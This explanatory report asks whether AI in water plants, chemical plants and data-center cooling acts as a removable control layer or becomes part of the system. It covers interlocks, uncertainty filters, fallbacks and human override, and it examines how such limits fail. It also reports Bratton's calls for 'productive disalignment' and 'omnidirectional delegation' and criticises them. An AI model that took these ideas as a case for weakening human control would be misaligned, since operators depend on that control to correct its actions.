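# Is AI in physical infrastructure a control layer or part of the environment?

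## Two views of AI in infrastructure, and four questions that separate them

AI in physical infrastructure is software that helps run waterworks, power networks, factories, vehicles and similar equipment. A typical program reads sensors, predicts what the equipment will do next and adjusts valves, pumps or motors accordingly, often without a person approving each step. Some people see this software as a removable control layer added to a system they already understand. Others see it as a new part of how the system behaves, which anyone who wants to understand the system has to study along with the pipes and wires.

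K-water, South Korea's state water company, runs a treatment plant at Hwaseong that fits both descriptions. The plant can process 260,000 cubic meters a day with 25 employees, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a company presentation, describes how AI runs all eight treatment steps. Every one to five minutes, statistical models trained on one to three years of operating data take in fresh readings and adjust the inlet valves, chlorine, filter schedule and other settings. To dose the coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as muddy or full of algae, then predicts the dose and injects it. Operators used to set the dose from a laboratory test and a reference table, and needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

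Shin describes the result as AI integrated with existing human-operated systems. On that account, the old plant remains and the AI controls its dosing pump better. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, says the same installation adjusts by itself after heavy rain, so that it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". On that account, the plant depends on the AI to get through a crisis. The two accounts agree on the equipment but imply different answers to a question neither discusses, which is what would happen if someone switched the AI off during a flood.

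The benefits are less certain than either account suggests. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports savings of more than 4% on chemicals and more than 5% on electricity, while the Blue Dot Network reports 14% and 10%. Kim Seung-hwan (2026) reported in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that 5 of 17 sites in a separate government pilot of "smart" sewage plants used more power or chemicals during the project. The pilot had no performance standard. The "smart" plants did not necessarily use AI, but the results are a reason to want measurements from someone other than the owner.

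### The two views at full strength

The layer view holds that AI in infrastructure is an add-on that extends human control, and that people can bound it or remove it. Some of the best evidence for it comes from a chemical plant. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column where operators once adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Conventional automatic control had not managed to hold the liquid level steady while also recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, on how the company handed the job to reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. (Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the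 coverage.)

The software learned on a simulator. For the next six months it only proposed settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Then the company let it move the valves within limits set by fixed rules. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations, and operators can still stop the AI and return to conventional control. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has been in routine use for more than four years.

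Someone can hold the layer view while accepting that the AI is complex and that no one understands its inner workings, as long as something simpler surrounds it and backs it up. Standards bodies have thought along similar lines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international guidance on placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Government guidance also depicts a plant as a stack of levels and places AI within that stack.

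The environment view holds that AI in infrastructure is part of the system's own behavior and that people have to study it as such. In its strong form, it claims that operators eventually can't return to the plant as it was without the AI, because the flows, the staffing and the habits of everyone nearby have formed around it. The weak form, that AI affects the plant, is trivial because everything in a plant does. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI and security in critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and transport whose failure would seriously harm the public), recommends that operators govern frontier AI as a "socio-technical dependency" and not as a plug-in tool. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in tightly coupled networks a small AI failure can spread far beyond where it began. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton goes further and argues that people live inside AI.

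Both views are compatible with limits on AI. *SoK* itself recommends that AI in high-risk settings have authority that is limited, observable and reversible. The two camps can install the same off switch, but they disagree about how much anyone can conclude from its existence.

People who design factory controls have a version of the same disagreement. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize most industrial AI for being an add-on to a traditional core. They propose making AI the core, with an agent that would read a description of the task, write the control program, install it and revise it as the task changes. Their demonstration is small, with three colored lights standing in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. The program that controls the equipment is still ordinary deterministic code, because they consider direct real-time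 control by AI too risky.

### Feedback, delay and the closed loop

In control engineering, the controlled system is the physical process that someone wants to steer, such as a cooling plant, a road or a power network. A controller is any device, program or person that measures the controlled system and acts on it. A thermostat is a controller, and so was the operator at Hwaseong who used a laboratory test and a dosing table.

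Feedback arises when two systems influence each other. The textbook by Åström and Murray uses the governor of a steam engine as an early example. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows, the balls drop back, and the throttle opens again. The engine and the governor each affect the other's speed, so explaining either one as simply the cause of the other leads to circular reasoning. Åström and Murray conclude that one has to analyze the system as a whole. This whole is called the closed loop, and it consists of the controlled system and its controllers, each responding to the other.

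Loops are also harder to calculate than chains. When one system feeds the next in a chain, an engineer can work out how the pair behaves from how each behaves alone. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that in a loop this works neatly only for special classes, such as systems whose outputs vary in proportion to their inputs. For most others, engineers resort to simulation.

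Delay makes a system harder to control. A heater stays hot for some time after it switches off, so a thermostat that waits until the room reaches the target will overshoot. A good one cuts the heat early. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes a controller that keeps a simple system steady until a slow actuator (the part that carries out the controller's commands) is added. With the same control rule, the loop then becomes unstable, and the controller amplifies the swings it should damp. Seen this way, cutting the response time at Hwaseong from half an hour to a few minutes changed the plant's closed loop as well as saving labor.

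The view that AI is part of the environment is familiar to control engineers, who learn in a first course that predicting how a regulated engine behaves means including the regulator. Organizations mostly treat the controller as a separate part, for decent reasons. A contract has to list what a supplier will deliver. A safety case, the written argument that an installation is safe enough to run, usually covers the installation part by part. Someone also has to be responsible if something breaks. At Hwaseong, for example, two companies handled autonomous operation, six handled energy and pumps, five maintenance sensors, and three video, according to the Blue Dot Network.

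That is a sensible way to buy things, but the boundary between the contracts doesn't match any physical division in the water. The inlet valves and outlet pumps both change how much water the plant is holding, and different groups of companies are responsible for them. Nothing suggests that the two have ever clashed, and the lead contractor, BizData, worked on both, which is the sort of arrangement that would prevent a clash.

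Much of the dispute between the two views comes from this mismatch. The layer view describes how people buy, certify and take responsibility for AI, and the environment view describes how the equipment behaves once the AI is running. Both can be right, but people go wrong when they apply a conclusion from one to the other, such as assuming that the system is fine because the part passed its test.

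### Two controllers that each pass their test

A few lines of arithmetic show how that inference fails. Let $x$ be the distance of some quantity from its target, say the level in a tank. At each step a controller reads $x$ and makes a correction $u$, so that

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u.$$

Suppose the controller sets $u = -1.2x$, which overcorrects slightly. Starting from 10, the quantity goes to −2, then 0.4, then −0.08, and settles near zero. This controller would pass any reasonable acceptance test.

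Now a second department installs an identical controller that doesn't account for the first. Both read 10, and both subtract 12. The quantity goes to −14, then 19.6, then −27.4, and the swings keep growing. If each controller multiplies its reading by 0.6 instead of 1.2, the sequence is again 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08.

In general, with $n$ identical controllers of strength $k$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - nk$, so $x$ settles only if $nk$ lies between 0 and 2. One controller of strength 1.2 is within that range, but two have a combined strength of 2.4, which is outside it. An inspector could take either device apart and find nothing wrong with it, because the instability comes from their combined strength.

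At a strength of 1.0, a controller working alone is ideal because it takes 10 to 0 in a single step. But two controllers tuned this way never settle, because together they send 10 to −10 and back again forever.

Halving the strengths worked only when the measurements were fresh. If both controllers use 0.6 but act on a reading that is one step old, and the earlier reading was also 10, the quantity goes 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep widening.

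Modules that are each stable can become unstable once feedback connects them, whether or not they use AI. *Modular decomposition and analysis of biological networks* (2014) makes this point about living cells, and two badly placed thermostats would have the same problem. With AI, however, the number 1.2 may not appear on any data sheet, and it may change.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, sort AI controllers into five levels by how much they can alter while running. At the lowest level, the control rule is fixed. At the next level, the controller tunes its own parameters. Higher-level controllers choose among ready-made strategies or rearrange how their components connect, and at the top level the controller can revise its own goals. Eslami and Yu put all of these changeable things into the same equations as the physical quantities, which expresses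 the environment view mathematically. Each kind of change has a standard proof of stability if it happens slowly or seldom enough, but these proofs do not cover combinations of changes. A controller that both adapts and switches strategy can become unstable even if doing either alone would be harmless, so the engineer needs joint limits on the speed of adaptation, the frequency of switching and the length of delays.

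A party that can see every controller can check in advance how they work together. Before Yokogawa (2025) put several coordinated AI agents in charge of removing acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, it built a simulator of the plant and trained the agents in it. On a public road or a power network, there may be no party that can see every controller.

### Four questions

Asking the same four questions about each installation helps determine which view fits it. The questions are original to this report and do not come from any standard or textbook.

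1. Removal: can operators switch the AI off and still deliver acceptable service?
2. Prediction: can an engineer predict the system without modeling the AI?
3. Containment: do limits set outside the AI contain the harm it can do?
4. Adaptation: do people and other machines adapt to it?

An AI is fully a control layer if operators can remove it, engineers can leave it out of their predictions, outside limits contain it, and nobody has adapted to it. Real installations tend to meet only some of these conditions.

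Whether the AI can be removed depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable". Cutting the power to a controller is easy, but the system may not work without it. Åström and Murray recall that the Wright brothers' early aircraft was unstable by itself and flew only because the pilot corrected it continuously, so removing the controller meant losing the aircraft. At the ENEOS column, the fallback, the simpler mode that takes over when the AI is off, looks sound. But it uses more steam, since Yokogawa (2023) put steam use under the AI 40% below manual control. It also needs people who can operate the column, and in the same announcement Masataka Masutani of ENEOS named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges.

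The prediction question can favor the layer view even when the AI is not simple, because good control makes some quantities easier to predict. A visitor to a room with a thermostat can guess the temperature without knowing how thermostats work, but not the fuel bill. Likewise, the chlorine in Hwaseong's finished water ought to stay near its target whatever the model does. The filter schedule is harder to predict because its inputs, according to Shin, include the time-of-day price of electricity. The question therefore has to specify which quantity is being predicted.

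The two controllers also illustrate containment. Suppose that an engineer caps each correction at 10. From 10, both controllers compute −12, the cap cuts this to −10, and the quantity lands on −10. It returns to 10 on the next step and keeps swinging between the two values. The cap has stopped the runaway but hasn't restored the service, and whether it has contained the harm depends on what the permanent swing does to the equipment. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes two subtler failures. A system can break a limit on its way to a new setting, even if the setting is safe once reached. And if the limits rely on a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep in step with the real installation, the check becomes outdated as soon as someone replaces a pump without updating the twin.

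Adaptation is probably the hardest of the four to observe, because it is slow and no instrument records it. Operators lose practice, managers hire fewer of them, and engineers retune neighboring equipment to suit what the AI does. A rough test is to ask who would have to work differently if the AI were replaced overnight with another that met the same written specification. Enough adaptation can change the answer to the removal question from good to bad, even if nobody has changed the AI.

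The answers also depend on how large a system the question covers. K-water planned to extend its system to 43 plants. One plant that runs its filters when power is cheap makes no difference to the power network. If all 43 followed the same price by the same rule, they would act more like a single large customer, and a network planner might have to model software that each plant manager could reasonably ignore. This case is hypothetical, but the answer in the two-controller example also changed when the second device was included.

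The timescale matters just as much. Sharma and Pursiainen accept automation with no person in the loop for balancing a power grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. An off switch in a control room can't help in that time, though it may be a good safeguard over a day. In the design that Liu and colleagues propose, the machine's code looks fixed over a minute, but the AI may rewrite it many times over a year, so a year-long forecast that ignored the AI would rely on outdated code. At the ENEOS column, an operator who switches off the AI today can run the plant as before, but in twenty years the company may have nobody left who has ever set the valves by hand, even if the valves are the same.

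## Benjamin Bratton's argument that people live inside AI

The broadest form of the environment view is Benjamin Bratton's claim that people live in AI as well as with it. Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, made this the central claim of a public lecture in London on 3 July 2024. He directs Antikythera, a research program on computation supported by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The lecture came out of the program's summer studio on "cognitive infrastructures", meaning infrastructure that can sense, model and respond. e-flux's *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024), which announced the event, describes AI as a "real, material force" in the decision-making of physical systems.

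### From single minds to landscapes

Bratton starts by criticizing where people look for intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that if a machine could pass for a person in conversation, that would be reason enough to take its thinking seriously. Bratton said popular culture turned this into a requirement that a machine resemble a person before anyone counts it as intelligent. According to Antikythera's transcript, he objects more deeply to treating intelligence as something that one creature has inside its own head. He says natural intelligence evolved in open environments and arises when many agents, some simple and some complex, interact. He presumes that machine intelligence will develop the same way, so he looks for it in networks, factories and cities, and prefers the picture of "AI in the wild" to that of a brain in a box.

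This step is an analogy, and the recent history of AI doesn't obviously support it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned mostly from stored text in data centers rather than from contact with the physical world. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a partial answer in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that the text came from people communicating with one another, and that some models that reason step by step do better because they simulate an argument between several points of view. This is a fair case for thinking that intelligence is social, but a weaker reason to look for it in physical infrastructure such as a waterworks.

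Bratton's next point applies more easily to a waterworks. He compared cause and effect in a complex system to a row of falling dominoes. AI can push the first domino or be the result at the end, he said, but it can also be in every domino along the way. At Hwaseong, where AI runs all eight treatment steps, the coagulant dose affects how quickly the filters clog, which affects when they need washing. Anyone asking what "the AI" did to the water would therefore have to specify which step they meant.

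Bratton explains how such a chain turns into surroundings with what he calls the ecological theory of automation. He argues that automation is older than machines. Living things could affect one another in countless ways, but some interactions settle into a pattern where the same input keeps producing the same output. Because the pattern repeats, other things can grow around it. In this theory, a factory is "second order" automation, a simplified version of what ecosystems already do. Bratton wants designers to ask how artificial routines can connect with natural ones without conflicting with them.

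The useful part of this theory is the link between regularity and dependence, which implies that a controller becomes harder to remove because it works well. Operators of an erratic dosing system stay alert and keep their reference tables up to date, but a system that gets the dose right every few minutes for five years lets the plant run with a smaller crew, who may never have used the tables. So a good answer to the prediction question can slowly lead to a bad answer to the removal question. Bratton's argument is stronger here than that of people who hold the layer view, who tend to treat reliability as a reason to worry less about the off switch.

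But regular behavior doesn't guarantee a stable whole. Bratton refers to "homeostatic" (self-steadying) cycles, yet fish stocks collapse. The two overcorrecting controllers in the earlier example also swung out of control together, though each followed a regular rule.

### Tools, telescopes and two-way alignment

Bratton argues that AI is more than a tool, using a distinction from *Summa Technologiae*, a nonfiction book that the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote in the early 1960s. An instrumental technology, such as Bratton's example of a bulldozer, matters mainly for the work it does. An existential technology also changes how people understand the world, as the telescope changed their idea of where the Earth is. Bratton counts computation as both.

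The distinction applies to infrastructure. The software at Hwaseong sorts incoming water into ten types, and if the staff came to think of the river in those types, the software would have changed their idea of what they are treating. But the AI in a treatment plant also moves the valves, whereas a telescope has no effect on the stars. Bratton's term "recursive simulations," from an essay that Long Now republished, fits this better. It refers to models that act back on whatever they model, and he includes digital twins among them. A program that predicts muddy water and doses for it changes the water that later readings measure. Engineers who retrain the program on those readings are partly training it on its own past decisions.

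Bratton made a similar point about cities in an earlier essay for the journal Glass Bead. He complained that "smart city" projects treat existing patterns of home, work and leisure as fixed, so that they are "misrecognized as controls when they are actually variables". The software optimizes for these patterns even though it will help to change them.

This leads to what Bratton calls bidirectional alignment. Alignment usually means getting an AI to do what people want. He accepts that for everyday purposes, since someone who asks an AI for one thing shouldn't get another. But in the long run, he expects AI and society to adapt to each other. The Long Now essay describes one-way alignment as inadequate and even dangerous as a long-term norm, and calls for "productive disalignment", which would drag society toward whatever AI reveals.

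The prediction that people will adapt to AI is probably correct, but it doesn't support the value judgment that they ought to, because people also adapt to bad systems, as commuters do to a bad timetable.

### From landscapes to agents

Bratton's later work pays more attention to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, an article adapted from the tenth-anniversary edition of his book *The Stack*, gives the most literal example of living inside AI. He calls anything that sends purposeful signals through a computing system a "User", whether it is a person, a robot or a tree with a sensor on it. By that definition, a passenger in a driverless car is "physically embedded inside another User".

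Bratton's *AGENTWORLD Brief* (2026) predicts that AI agents will eventually become physical and infrastructural, first fitting into the places people have made and then rebuilding those places around their own abilities. He thinks agents only look like tools, and that they take this form because people already have a role for tools.

The brief also takes a position on policy, which the 2024 lecture largely avoided. It argues that society and AI will adapt to each other best through "deep and rapid diffusion", with less coordination from above. Antikythera's *Agentworld x The Superdark Factory* (2026) lists a March 2026 lecture by Bratton on the same theme, "diffusionism", the view that cheap and widespread machine intelligence will be disruptive but overwhelmingly good in the long run. The brief also lists shifts from old thinking to new. In one of them, "Find problems by encountering them"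 replaces modeling problems in advance to prevent them.

That advice is at least arguable for office software, but it is bad for a chemical plant. Some problems in a butadiene plant may be so severe that the company gets no second chance. ENEOS did the reverse with its distillation column, where the AI had to pass simulator tests and a long trial before it could move a valve.

### Which parts someone could test

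In the lecture, Bratton said of his overall picture, "This is not our conclusion. It's our starting point." Treating it as a starting point means separating the claims that evidence could contradict from those that describe familiar equipment in new words.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| AI can sit at every link of a causal chain | List every controller in a plant and record which ones run on AI |
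| The most important interactions may take place between AIs, without people | Change one AI's settings and see whether others respond before any person does, and how much it matters |
| Other activity grows around reliable automation | Compare staffing, skills and neighboring equipment before installation and several years after |
| The whole landscape is a body for AI | Nothing obvious |
| AI is a kind of life | Depends on the definition of life |

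Calling a landscape a body may prompt good questions, but it wouldn't change any measurement at Hwaseong. The domino claim is more interesting with numbers. Suppose that each link passes on a disturbance 10% larger than the one it received. After eight links, the disturbance has grown by a factor of $1.1^8 \approx 2.1$. If each link shrinks it by 10% instead, the factor is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Whether AI at every link is a danger or a comfort therefore depends partly on how much each link amplifies or shrinks a disturbance, which an engineer can measure but Bratton doesn't discuss.

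Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian, Nick Obradovich and colleagues had turned a similar thought into a research program five years before the lecture. In "Machine behaviour", published in *Nature* in 2019, they propose studying AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in their surroundings as well as by examining how they are built. They adapt four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behavior. For the dosing software at Hwaseong, Tinbergen's questions would go roughly like this:

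- Mechanism: which readings produced today's dose?
- Development: how did the training data shape the way the software responds?
- Function: what does this behavior do for K-water, so that the company keeps it?
- Evolution: how did the behavior spread, for example by engineers copying a successful model to another plant?

Rahwan and colleagues also distinguish three scales of study: a single machine, a group of machines, and machines together with people. The two overcorrecting controllers show why the choice of scale matters. The proposed methods include experiments that vary the input and record the output, and statistical studies of systems already in use. Some of this is hard to do with infrastructure. A researcher can show different web pages to a thousand randomly chosen users but would not be allowed to randomize the chlorine in a city's water, so much of the work would have to happen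 in simulators or during planned tests.

Rahwan and colleagues borrow methods from biology but warn against taking the comparison with animals too far. Bratton, by contrast, told his audience he meant the evolution of AI "quite literally". Engineers seem to lose nothing they would need by adopting the more modest view of Rahwan and colleagues.

### The case for AI as a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two computer scientists hold that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but which people managed through ordinary institutions. They argue mainly against people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control. Bratton disagrees with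 those people too, since Evans and colleagues also reject the idea of one giant machine mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three processes. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion is the slow process by which organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion runs decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators limit its speed, which gives people time to respond. As AI takes over more tasks, more human work consists of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. The means of control are mostly familiar from other engineering: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, and permissions no wider than the task needs. They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing to absorb and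 recover from failures, including ones nobody predicted.

The ENEOS column could be their showcase, since the safeguards there were ordinary engineering and nobody needed a theory of machine minds.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects the idea that people can control AI without new technical advances. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from AI's gradual impacts to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technology. The second objection is sound, because something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Whether the first holds probably depends on the job. A program that adjusts two valves within fixed limits is much easier to control than an agent that writes its own control programs. Narayanan and Kapoor do recognize the difficulty. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes later work they coauthored with others, which proposes measuring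 an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged. A dosing system, for example, could be accurate on average and still fail during a flood.

Their comparison with electricity also counts against the layer view. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around electric power. By then, nobody could have gone back to steam by removing a layer. Electricity is a very normal technology, and people live inside it. Being able to control a technology therefore doesn't mean being able to remove it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people can control AI is much stronger than any support it gives to the idea that they could remove it.

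### Leveson and the safety of whole systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a view of systems similar to Bratton's by studying accidents, but her version keeps people in charge. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did so. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the air.

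The computer did what its programmers had asked, and a low-oil signal from a gearbox is a minor event. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers cannot establish it by checking parts one at a time. Her theory treats accidents as failures of control. A system has safety constraints, such as "never add catalyst without enough cooling", and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. A control structure enforces these constraints at many levels, from legislators and regulators through company managers to operators, software and valves. Higher levels send orders and limits to lower ones, which report back. Every controller, human or machine, needs a model of the process it controls, and many accidents begin when that model no longer matches reality.

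Analysts using the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on this theory look for four kinds of unsafe action. A controller may fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. In an imaginary analysis of coagulant dosing at Hwaseong, these would be no dose when muddy water arrives, a heavy dose into clear water, the right dose half an hour late, and a storm dose that ends before the storm does. For each, the analyst asks what could make the software treat the action as correct. A fouled sensor, for instance, might lead it to classify floodwater as clear. The analyst then asks who would notice, from what information, and whether that person could act in time.

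Bratton and Leveson would both refuse to judge the AI apart from its surroundings. But Leveson also writes down which person or organization has to enforce each constraint, and Bratton's account has no equivalent step. She is wary of blame because people who expect it tend to hide what happened, but assigning a duty in advance is different from blaming someone afterward.

### Who answers for an environment

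If AI is seen as part of the environment, like the weather, people may overlook the responsibility of the company that bought it and the manager who cut the night shift. *Agentic AI*, an abstract for the AAP 2026 Conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, makes the same objection to the word "agentic". It argues that the term presents the statistical model as the main actor while "the human decision-makers vanish into the background".

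Bratton's writing is open to the charge. The Agentworld brief lists a shift from "Humans in charge" to "Omnidirectional delegation", and it leaves to future research the question of how anyone could assign legal or moral accountability to an agent whose identity is only provisional. The verb "evolve" also obscures who is behind the AI at Hwaseong, which K-water decided to have and identifiable companies installed under contract.

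The best reply is that people mostly live in built environments, which have owners. A tenant can't remove a building's load-bearing walls, but a court can still hold the landlord responsible for them. Similarly, Rahwan and colleagues point out that a dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, though it is still worth studying how dogs behave. Describing AI as part of a system's behavior explains why something happened but doesn't settle who had a duty to prevent it.

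The environment view makes responsibility clearer in one respect. If responsibility is assigned by component, the two departments whose controllers each passed an acceptance test can produce their certificates, and nobody has to explain why the tank swung out of control. An investigator who starts from the closed loop will ask who had the duty to test the controllers together, and will have found the problem if nobody did.

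Evans and colleagues suggest some mechanisms for this. They want institutions in which people and AI systems fill defined roles and check one another, as judges and attorneys do in a courtroom. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. They also insist that "humans remain in the loop". The proposal deals with responsibility better than the brief does, but it has gaps. A regulator can't fine an AI auditor, so a person or organization must still be accountable for each role. And in a physical plant, an auditing AI with the power to intervene would be another controller in the loop that someone would have to test along with the others.

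The environment view doesn't have to blur responsibility, although Bratton's version often does. Leveson's approach largely corrects this by attaching a named duty to each constraint. It is easiest to apply where a single company owns the building, the equipment and the AI. It is hardest where many owners share one system and none has authority over the rest, because someone must create the missing duty before anyone can hold it.

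## Google's automated data-center cooling

At a Google data center, one company owns the building, the cooling equipment and, through its AI laboratory DeepMind, the software that runs the cooling. The servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Water carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it into the outside air. When the weather is too warm for the towers alone, the plant also runs chillers, which are large refrigeration machines.

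In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, the Google engineer Jim Gao explained why the settings are hard to choose. A small change in the target air temperature shifts the load on the chillers, towers and pumps, which changes the efficiency of each machine. Standard formulas often gave large errors because they missed these interactions. Gao instead trained a neural network on about two years of readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's average PUE in 2013 was 1.12, meaning 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units used for computing. The network's predictions were off by 0.004 on average.

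Google's cooling project became a standard example of AI as an add-on, but it began from the premise of the environment view, that nobody can predict how the plant will behave by studying its machines one at a time.

### From advice to control

The first version only recommended settings. Evans and Gao (2016) described it in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. One group of networks predicted PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the plant's operating limits. On a typical test day at a live site, PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Energy use for cooling fell by 40%.

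The saving is smaller for the building as a whole. Evans and Gao equate that figure to a 15% cut in total overhead, which also includes things like electrical losses. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and reduce the building's total electricity use by 1.6%. This is a lot of money at Google's scale, but a data center can run well without the saving.

The operators asked for the cooling to be automated. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned new practices from the system's recommendations but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer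 mistakes. The new system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who had to approve each one would probably either have time for little else or stop reading them.

### How a decision reaches the equipment

Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. Out of billions of possible actions, the software discards those in which it has low confidence and those that would break the operators' safety limits. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data center, where the local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

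Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but explain only some of them, so several of the purposes below are inferences.

| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and dropping low-confidence actions | Acting on a guess in conditions the networks have rarely met |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | A bad instruction that one set of checks lets through |
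| Continuous monitoring | The plant drifting past a safety limit after an action looked fine |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | The AI staying in charge after it has broken a limit |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | Sudden changes of setting that strain the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The plant following old instructions after a lost connection |
| Conventional rules as backup | Having nothing to run the plant with once the AI is off |
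| Human override | Problems that the automatic checks miss |

The checks differ in how much they depend on the AI. If the networks are confident and wrong, the uncertainty estimate won't help, but the local control system can still reject the instruction. The backup rules run without the networks. However, all the automatic checks depend on sensors, and none can enforce a limit that nobody has written down.

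Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, Gamble and Gao reported that savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. They compared the energy used per ton of cooling, a standard industry unit, with the plants' performance before AI control.

This is weaker evidence than the on-and-off test of 2016, because anything else that changed at the sites over those months could have affected the result. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible but hard to check from a single rising curve. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites an objection to the 2016 figure too, that it was not reproducible.

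### Two buildings on alternate days

A later experiment outside Google's own buildings had a better design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind and Google's work with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings. The other served a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

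For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch so that the previous controller's effects wouldn't distort the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, and it kept within the comfort and safety limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so the AI was compared with a better controller than most buildings have.

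Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers, and they give far more detail about it. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is stricter and won't count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.) Every five minutes the software generates about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the same data, then predict the energy use and the future sensor readings for each combination. If $\mu$ is their average prediction for some reading, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions and $u$ is the upper limit, a combination survives only if

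$$\mu + \sigma \le u.$$

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If the spread of their predictions is 0.5°F, the cautious estimate is 44.7°F and the combination passes. If the spread is 1.0°F, the estimate is 45.2°F and the software rejects the combination. The more the networks disagree, the further below the limit their average prediction must be. About 5% of the time, the software deliberately tries a promising action whose outcome is uncertain, because otherwise it would never collect data on anything new. That action must pass the same filter.

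The ten networks' predictions could agree and still be wrong, and something close to this happened early on. The old controller rarely changed some settings, so its data showed little about their effects. The networks learned to ignore those settings and predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and cooling demand. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. The team caught the problem by testing the models against a few dozen known relationships, such as the waste from running two chillers when demand is low. They then cut the number of inputs and trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, even though they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

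Writing down the 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings was also difficult. Building managers could easily recognize a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. When limits conflicted so badly that no action was permitted, control went back to the rules. The team relaxed other limits that stopped the AI from doing things the old controller did routinely.

The remaining difficulties came from the plant itself. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and scale build up, and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. In cold weather a plant may be able to cool without running its compressors, which changes the available settings. The software had about a minute to choose among 100,000 candidate actions. Some actions take effect in five minutes, while others matter for weeks. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks predicted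 only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used handwritten rules to decide how many chillers to run.

### What operators learned from the AI

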